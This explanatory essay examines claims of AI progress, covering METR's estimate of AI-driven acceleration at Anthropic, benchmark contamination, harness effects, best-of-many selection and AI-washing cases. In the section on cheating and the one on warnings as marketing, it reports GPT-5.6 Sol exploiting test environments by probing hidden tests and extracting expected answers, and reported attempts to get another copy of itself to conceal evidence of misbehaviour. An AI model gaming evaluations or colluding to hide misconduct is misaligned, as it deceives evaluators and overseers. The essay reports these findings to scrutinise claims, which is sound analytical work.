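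| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise | Benchmarks, interviews and private evidence |

The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it doesn't account for which models METR included. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on what METR assumes about the difficulty of the tasks, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

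The assumption matters because it determines the spacing of the index. On the ECI's logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 55% on a benchmark adds 0.2 units, and a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. On a straight-line scale, the two rises would be equal. Anthropic's newest models already score near the maximum on many of the index's benchmarks, so their progress looks much larger on the logistic scale than on a straight-line one. The choice of scale has less effect on the progress of older models.

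METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later gains look larger than they were. In that case, 1.9 is an overestimate and the true figure is probably nearer 1.4. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. A comparison with rivals would then hide some of Anthropic's progress, and 1.4 would probably be too low.

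A single jump is also easy to mistake for a lasting change of pace. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year, and one year an unusually large model adds another 9. The total of 19 looks like a 1.9-fold acceleration, but the index will rise by only 10 points the following year. Todd interpreted Claude Mythos roughly this way, and Mowshowitz accepts that this reading is possible based on the released models alone.

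The unreleased models make this explanation less likely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three recent ones, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Their scores stayed on the steeper line, and including the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. A few months of results are too little to show how long the faster pace will last.

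The results also cover only well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. METR doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to messier work. But 1.9 might be too low, because growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in the models' practical effects, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text. The public figures make some acceleration likely, but they aren't enough to choose confidently between 1.4 and 2.

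### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute use grew every year before October 2025 as well as after. Suppose its training compute triples each year, and each tripling adds 10 points to the index. Compute then adds 10 points a year throughout, so it cannot explain why the index starts rising by 19 points a year. To produce that increase, compute would have had to start growing about eightfold a year (3^1.9 ≈ 8). METR had Anthropic's compute figures, so this is one of its better-supported conclusions.

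With compute ruled out, the remaining possible causes of the acceleration are hiring, new data, a research breakthrough and the use of AI. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that any of the first three might have started the acceleration, but that they don't explain why it has lasted. METR thinks such factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

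The 80% figure is AI's share of the acceleration, so how much AI speeds up progress also depends on the size of the acceleration, which is disputed. If Anthropic's rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the rate would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2/1.2). If the rate has risen only to 1.4, AI accounts for 0.32 of the increase and makes progress about 1.3 times as fast (1.4/1.08).

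METR had a general reason to suspect an unusual cause. Research tends to have diminishing returns, and AI progress depends heavily on compute, so doubling the pace would normally require a very large increase in some other input. If, for example, the pace rose with the 0.3 power of research labour, doubling it would take about ten times as much labour (10^0.3 ≈ 2). A company can hardly increase its research staff tenfold in a year, but its use of AI agents can grow that much.

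Hiring is still a serious alternative explanation for the acceleration. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher called it probably the biggest factor, and that the company's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. The length of the acceleration is good evidence against a single purchase of data as the cause, but weaker evidence against hiring, because a company can keep adding staff. METR could examine this possibility more closely than outsiders can, because it had data on headcount and on who was responsible for which advances. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so readers can't see how METR separated the effect of new employees from the effect of better tools.

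### The poll that reported a twelvefold gain

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated in October that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had given roughly half that figure for Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR, however, estimates that progress has only doubled.

One reason is that employees answered a different question. Suppose a 100-day research project involves 55 days of writing code and setting up experiments, and 45 days of waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding and setup 12 times as fast, they take less than five days, but the whole project still takes about 50. Employees could correctly report a twelvefold speedup in coding and setup while the company's research only doubles in speed.

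The extra work may also be less valuable than the earlier work. Brinsa describes a researcher who told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up. With AI they try many more of their ideas. But if they used to choose the most promising experiments, they will on average learn less from the additional ones.

The answers are hard to trust. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In May, before the poll, METR (2026) had reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. That section relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions, and developers in its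 randomised trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

Output is an unreliable measure of how much AI speeds up development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress. They would also be consistent with a pace 1.3 or 3 times as fast, so they do little to narrow the estimate.

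### Whether Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more specific objection in a response to METR, added in November 2026 to the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). When nostalgebraist separates the ECI frontier by company, the 2024 acceleration comes from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no comparable change in 2024, but their rate of improvement also roughly doubles in late 2025.

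Few people would credit AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because agents then were not good enough to help much with research. Nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration should have a different cause. Both companies may have sped up when they began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic did later. The frontier is not moving at four times its original pace, as it might be if AI assistance had doubled the pace again.

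Under this objection, Anthropic is still improving faster. The objection even provides some independent support for that part of METR's conclusion, since the change is visible in the ordinary ECI, without Anthropic's own index or unreleased models. But it weakens the argument that AI assistance is the cause. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's scores kept rising along the steeper line after 2024, and AI agents weren't needed to sustain that pace. A lasting acceleration at Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence of AI assistance than Rodriguez's summary suggests.

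METR did consider catching up, and says its estimate might be too high if Anthropic progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025. Reasoning could also have started the acceleration and AI assistance sustained it. If the gains from reasoning were fading, as Ge and colleagues predicted, AI assistance might have made up the difference and left the slope roughly unchanged. The public data isn't enough to distinguish this from a single lasting improvement due to reasoning.

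OpenAI's researchers also have strong AI agents, so its models are a useful comparison. If those agents greatly speed up research, OpenAI's models should eventually show a second acceleration, unless another source of progress slows meanwhile. As of autumn 2026, the general indices showed little sign of this. METR's 80% is a reasonable guess, and METR saw far more than the public did, but nostalgebraist's explanation fits most of the public evidence just as well.

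### What readers cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything not already public. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it.

Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe in public: important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in method that get better results from the same compute), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public version also lacks separate figures for the acceleration in each stage of training and for AI's contribution to each. Readers can examine the AECI result and look for a similar change in the ECI, but they can't reconstruct the 80% estimate or check METR's finding that nothing obvious would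 prevent further progress over the next 12 months.

Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Its team disagreed about the result, and "about twice" is the view of most of the staff who worked on the project. METR reached it by weighing the evidence as a whole, without a formula that another team could apply to the same data. Someone who trusts METR's judgement should give the conclusion considerable weight, but much less than they would give a result that others had replicated.

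Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. That is a real drawback of publishing the details, but it doesn't rule out a private check by a second evaluator. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should ask to see the full report.

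### Anthropic's lower estimate in August

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company stated that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low. It was less sure of this than before because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

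METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but most readers would have imagined something much lower. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

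The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic made a factor of two a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the two conditions for reaching it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to its research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, and not from faster growth in compute or other inputs. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development by the time it reaches the threshold.

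So a company has a commercial reason to describe its progress as fast, but near a threshold like this it also has a regulatory reason to describe it as slightly slower. No public evidence shows that Anthropic chose the lower figure for this reason, and its private doubts were both that the figure might be too high and that it might be too low. But a reader who lowers every company claim would have made the August error worse.

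METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks, from her reading of the later assessment, that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

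The public evidence supports her more on the overall pace than on the cause. By METR's central figures, Anthropic is progressing at about twice its rate before October 2025. But if AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration, Anthropic is progressing 1.67 times as fast as it would without AI, so it could still truthfully claim a factor below two on that comparison. The threshold also refers to the fastest sustained rate in the past. If Anthropic once sustained a faster pace than its average from March 2024 to October 2025, the relevant multiple is smaller than METR's.

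Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's position. Cotra reports that Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, says it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies routinely use these filings to warn investors about possible events, so the phrase is weak evidence about timing, but it is a clear change from August. On 5 November McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

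### When faster research leads to still faster research

AI assistance can double the pace of research once without causing further acceleration. Whether research keeps accelerating depends on how much each new model speeds it up and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

Let T be the time needed to develop one generation of models. Suppose each generation makes research s times as fast, while the next equally large improvement takes d times as much work. Then:

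T(next) = T · d/s

If s is greater than d, each generation arrives sooner than the last. The table starts with a generation that takes six months.

| Speed-up per generation (s) | Added difficulty (d) | Months for generations 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.1, 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 6, 7.5, 9.4, 11.7, 14.6 |

AI helps in all three rows, but progress accelerates only in the top one. In the middle row, each model makes research 50% faster, and that entire gain is needed to keep the pace steady. So large productivity gains among Anthropic's staff don't show that the company has entered a self-sustaining loop.

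Growth in staff and compute also speeds up research. Suppose that, in the bottom row's case, Anthropic also increases these inputs enough to make research 1.3 times as fast with each generation. The combined speed-up is 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56, slightly more than the added difficulty of 1.5, so progress accelerates. AI contributes to this acceleration but can't sustain it alone, so progress will slow down once the company can no longer increase its spending at that rate.

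Even in the top row, progress can't accelerate without limit. If each generation kept taking a fifth less time than the last, an infinite number of generations would fit into 30 months. Some steps, such as training runs, take time however quickly AI writes code. If one of the six months is a training run that AI can't shorten, the other five can keep shrinking, but a generation will never take less than a month. Other limits, such as a shortage of data or of compute for experiments, could slow progress earlier.

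METR looked for such limits and found no convincing evidence that any would take hold within 12 months. It is not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. It also pointed to signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, as one would expect if s were greater than d. But nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line in Anthropic's ECI scores since late 2025, which is closer to the middle row. Cotra writes in the subtitle of her post that *if* acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

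Most of the data needed to estimate s and d for Anthropic are redacted, particularly the estimates of algorithmic progress. The values could also change. METR found that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life" in this more autonomous work. If AI does more of the research on its own, including choosing which experiments are worth running, each new model could speed up research by more than the last one did.

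## How a claim can overstate a gain

METR's estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on benchmark scores, and a score can rise by more than the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, the model's training data may have included the answers, or a company may have tested 20 versions and published the best result. The people who report an inflated score may sincerely believe it. Most of the measured cases of inflation come from programming and puzzle games.

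### Answers seen in training, and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem consists of a real bug report and the code from before the project's programmers fixed the bug. The model writes a fix, which must pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and removed those they considered unfair. Announcements of new models soon routinely included scores on it.

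OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests were too strict, including one that accepted a fix only if it contained a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions. Other tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one problem describes a single bug but has tests for three.

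Faults like these normally make a model look worse than it is, because they cause correct fixes to be rejected. But they can inflate a score if the model also saw the test problems or their answers during training, which is called contamination. A model that has memorized the original fix will use the right function name, while a better programmer who hasn't seen it will fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and in its reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

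Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on a 500-problem benchmark. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Contamination could have produced a gain of that size, though OpenAI did not show that it had.

OpenAI also used GPT-5 to test what three other models had memorized. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and fix word for word from only the problem's identification code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code. All the models had clearly seen some of the problems, but this doesn't show how much memorization raised their scores. OpenAI's evidence therefore doesn't fully support its conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real programming. Its audit was also likely to miss tests that wrongly accept bad fixes, because those are most likely to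 turn up among the problems that models pass, and OpenAI reviewed the ones that o3 often failed.

OpenAI recommended that companies switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. This time the reviewers did find tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. An automated review with human supervision found this fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and a separate panel of engineers found it in 9.4%.

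The best score, 80.3%, is suspiciously high given these results. The automated review classed 27.4% of tasks as broken. A model that solved every sound task and every task with weak tests, but none of the other broken ones, would score about 77%, or about 75% using the engineers' figures. To reach 80.3%, a model must have passed some tasks it should have failed. It may have guessed well, remembered the answer or copied it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied the fix from the project's stored history.

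Broken tasks can't explain the whole rise, though. Going from failing all of them to passing all of them would have added about 30 points. The remaining gain, at least 27 points, came from tasks in which OpenAI found no fault.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and scores more for finishing in fewer moves. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the day the model launched in September 2026. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

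OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why memory matters so much. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, with about a sixth of the output.

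Memory also mattered more than reasoning in ARC Prize's results for Astra. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the harness with OpenAI's memory features, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness with maximum reasoning.

After the launch, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the same comparison in its own coverage, points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that only Sol's score came from the standard harness. In that harness, the gain from Sol to Astra was 55 points, not 92, so the change of harness accounted for 40% of the apparent gain. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, although it scores about 30% in the standard one. A near-perfect score in a specially built harness is therefore poor evidence that Astra is ahead of its rivals.

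Still, both scores are valid. OpenAI uses the higher score's memory settings in its products, and any customer can turn them on. The standard harness is better for comparing models under identical conditions, while the other better shows what a customer could achieve. A claim of progress can use either one, as long as the old and new models both ran in it.

### Cheating

A model can also get a high score by breaking the rules of the test. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden method as cheating. In one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions to learn about the tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

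METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. At a doubling time of four months, the choice of counting rule can change the figure as much as about a year and a half of progress would.

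Each rule has a drawback. If METR counts cheating as success, it credits Sol with programming work that Sol didn't do. If it counts cheating as failure, the horizon may be too low, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks, so little limits the estimate, which rises to 11,400 hours, or over five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks.

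An evaluator who relied on automatic scoring and didn't check for cheating would have reported a figure close to the highest one. Evaluators may also get different results because, as METR notes, the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### Spending more on each attempt

A model can often raise its score by reasoning for longer, which costs more. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how much of the improvement on three benchmarks went together with higher spending. They matched test results with the prices that companies charged between April 2024 and November 2025, and then fitted two equations:

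logit(score) = α + β·t

logit(score) = α + β′·t + γ·log(price)

Here t is time in years, price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, and logit(s) is ln(s/(1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. β is the overall rate of improvement, and β′ is the rate at a constant price. If β′ is much smaller than β, much of the progress came with higher running costs.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, β was 1.30 and β′ was 0.68. A model that starts at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the rate given by β, but only 66% at the rate given by β′. The difference was smaller on SWE-bench Verified (1.10 and 0.89) and on a set of competition mathematics problems (2.60 and 2.20).

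These figures come from models that offered the best score for their price. When Gundlach and colleagues looked only at the seven models that had set records on GPQA-Diamond, the rate was 1.00 whether or not they controlled for price. Seven models is a small sample, but the result is evidence against the claim that half of companies' record scores came simply from spending more. Newer models may also be better and more expensive for the same reason, such as size, in which case controlling for price removes some real progress.

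The cost of reaching any given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running whichever model had the highest score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. If computing becomes 10 times cheaper but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much of it, the best available result costs 10 times as much as before. The AI that a hospital could buy on a fixed budget would improve more slowly than the record scores, although the hospital could buy last year's performance for much less.

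OpenAI reported the time per task with one of Astra's launch results. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate ordinary computer programs, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes, so longer runs can't explain the gain. However, in Artificial Analysis tests cited by TNW, Astra cost about 75% more per task than Sol at maximum effort.

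### Reporting the best of many tries

Suppose that a buyer tests six planning tools on 30 plans each, and that every tool has the same true success rate of 70%. Each tool's score will differ from 70% by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) ≈ 0.084

or about 8 points. On average, the highest of six independent values from a normal distribution is 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. The best tool is therefore expected to score about 70 + 1.27 × 8.4 ≈ 81%. It seems to be 11 points better than a typical tool, although all six are equally good. If the buyer tests the winner on 30 new plans, its expected score is 70% again. The same arithmetic is relevant to the best-tool figure from the US Air Force's planning experiments.

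The inflation grows with the number of tools and shrinks with the number of plans:

| Equally good tools tested | Expected best score on 30 plans | Expected best score on 300 plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 75% | 71% |
| 6 | 81% | 73% |
| 27 | 87% | 75% |

The table's figures apply only if the tools' scores vary independently. If all six tools are tested on the same 30 plans and tend to get the same ones wrong, their scores will tend to rise and fall together, so the best score will be closer to the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the expected best score of the six is about 77.5% instead of 81%.

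Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, study this problem for related versions of one language model. In their examples, choosing the best of 27 versions requires the same allowance as choosing the best of 5 to 19 independent ones. The range is wide because outsiders can't see how similar a company's unpublished versions are. Similarity is hard to measure even with full data. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.90 across all test questions but only 0.46 for the average score that determined the ranking. A small mathematics test accounted for 91% of the chance variation in that average, and the models agreed much less on it than on the larger test.

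Yang and Chen took the number 27 from a documented case. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the votes determine each model's rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta did not have to publish the scores of versions it didn't release. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a smaller competitor of Meta and Google, and they disclose that Cohere had its own models on the site.

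Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. They were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is only statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from noise. The programmer Simon Willison thought the site's first replies ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and keep the winner.

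LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one part of their paper, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Both figures come from a simulation, and LMArena says Singh's team chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. LMArena's own estimate is 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. The experiment with identical copies also suggests an effect well below 100 points. The first copy's interval was about 21 points either side of its score, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that error, the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 22 points on average. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is genuine, because choosing the best one also produces a better model.

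Companies can also rerun a test under different conditions until the result improves, which two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call "benchmaxxing." Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found changes to five results, according to TNW. Astra's reported rate of false statements on one test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave Fortune a more innocent explanation, that models, harnesses and grading often keep changing until the last hours before a launch. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many runs OpenAI made and why it chose the ones it published.

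### When a false claim breaks the law

The scores described so far came from real tests of real systems, but some companies have claimed to have AI they lacked or results they never measured. This is called "AI washing", after "greenwashing". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, defines it as exaggerating or misrepresenting the use of AI to attract investors (40 Act Blog, 2024). US law has no separate offence of AI washing, so regulators use existing rules on advertising and fraud.

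In March 2024, the SEC brought its first cases over claims about AI, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia said it used AI to predict which companies and trends would succeed, and Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". In a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2024), the SEC's chair said both firms had told clients they were using AI in ways they were not. *The First Real Test*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

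The 40 Act Blog's *SEC Settles Charges with Advisers for Marketing Rule Violations* identifies the main legal basis for the charges as a rule on how investment advisers may advertise. Under that rule, the SEC had to show that the firms had made untrue or misleading statements about something that matters to clients. It didn't have to prove that the firms meant to deceive anyone or that a client lost money, or measure how good anyone's AI was.

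Fraud is harder to prove. In a civil case under the main US securities fraud rule, the SEC must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Criminal prosecutors must prove deliberate wrongdoing beyond a reasonable doubt. In April 2025, the SEC and the Justice Department brought parallel cases against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. They allege that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app's AI completed purchases without human help and succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. They say the automation rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand.

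The authorities allege that Saniger restricted access to an internal display of the automation rate and gave investors' orders priority, which could help show that he knew this. He has pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel describes the case as the first of its kind to head towards trial instead of a settlement. As of mid-2026, pretrial motions were due in September, and the court had set a status conference for 5 November.

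The SEC has also challenged a claim that Kubient, an advertising company, made to investors that its AI software prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than rival products. According to the SEC, the company had not analysed any actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, can act against a company that lacks adequate evidence for an advertised claim, even if the company did not intend to mislead. In April 2025, the FTC accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing had shown it to be 53% accurate on general text. Of these cases, this one is closest to the misuse of a benchmark because, according to the FTC, Workado had developed the detector for academic writing but sold it for text of all kinds.

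Few new government cases from 2026 concern what an AI system can do. Quinn Emanuel cites an April 2026 indictment of executives at a company that claimed to automate business tasks with AI, but the alleged false statements were about its finances. Private investors have been more active, filing 16 class actions related to AI in 2025, up from 15 in 2024 and seven in 2023. In *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, Velikodny (2026) blames competitive pressure for the spread of AI washing and calls on the SEC to enforce the law more aggressively.

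No regulator in these cases objected to a favourable test harness or to a score that was the best of many. Such scores are usually accurate for the test as it was run, so the law gives buyers little protection against them.

### Whether warnings of danger are marketing

Some critics think AI companies also exaggerate by warning about their own products. If a company says its next model could automate AI research or break into computer networks, it is also telling customers and investors that the model is very powerful. Such warnings are easy to make, and outsiders usually can't check them while the model is unreleased. Anthropic included one about its acceleration threshold in its share-sale filing.

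A commercial motive is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't make a warning false. METR's work at Anthropic supported the company's warnings about faster AI development. METR also thought Anthropic had understated the speedup in August, which would be odd if the company were trying to advertise it.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would support a warning about the model's dishonesty, but not a warning that it was about to take over AI research. METR saw Sol cheat repeatedly in its tests. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, which METR didn't witness, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

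Such outside tests aren't fully independent. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions because of this, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. METR also advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Its findings are still much better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, especially where they are unflattering to OpenAI.

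### Six checks on a claimed gain

The following checks start with the easiest. A buyer can begin the first four by asking the company questions, but the last two require someone to examine the system's work or run a new test. If a claim fails a check, the full gain is less likely to be real, though some of it may be.

1. **Find out which part of the work the AI did.** Logs that separate automated steps from human ones rule out the kind of AI washing alleged at Nate.
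2. **Compare the old and new systems in the same harness.** This rules out harness effects, which supplied 37 of the 92 points in the popular comparison between Sol and Astra.
3. **Compare them at the same cost per attempt.** A gain that remains at a constant price can't be the result of higher spending.
4. **Ask how many tools, versions and runs the company tried, then retest the winner on new cases.** The retest rules out best-of-many selection. If a retest isn't possible, the number of tries gives a rough limit on the inflation. A ward assistant that agrees with physicians in 88% of 500 cases has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so choosing the best of 27 equally good versions would add only about 3 points. Selection alone could not explain a 12-point gain over last year's version.
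5. **Have experts read a sample of the attempts, including successful ones.** Reading the failures reveals tests that reject good answers. Reading the successes reveals cheating and tests that accept bad answers. The check can rule these faults out as the main cause of a gain, but not as the cause of a point or two, unless the sample is large.
6. **Test the system on private cases that its developers have never seen.** This rules out contamination. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes how ARC Prize reports leading scores only on puzzles that it keeps out of public view. It also had people solve the puzzles first, which guards against impossible tasks. If the public and private cases are equally difficult, the drop in score between them gives an estimate of how many points came from having seen the public ones.

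## From test scores to dependable work

A claimed gain can pass all six checks and still make little difference at work. The checks can show that a system has become better at its test, but a test is usually more self-contained and clearly defined than real work. As Lee points out, real tasks are often connected to other tasks and depend on other people. Sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the work was any good.

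Decisions also lack an automatic check. A program with a bug fails its tests, but a patient may recover despite a poor treatment or die despite the right one. Staff therefore can't tell from a single outcome whether a decision was good.

### When the context is missing

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, from autumn 2025, was an early test of models on ordinary office work. It has tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compared each model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the best model nearly matched the professionals overall. Models did well when the prompt contained the brief, the data and the formatting rules. They seemed to do worse in occupations where people must work out what a client really wants or make judgements that go beyond the data.

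Those models are now more than a year old, but a 2026 experiment found a similar weakness in newer ones. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how researchers asked the teams behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them, and could not look up the answers because they were unpublished. The teams reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

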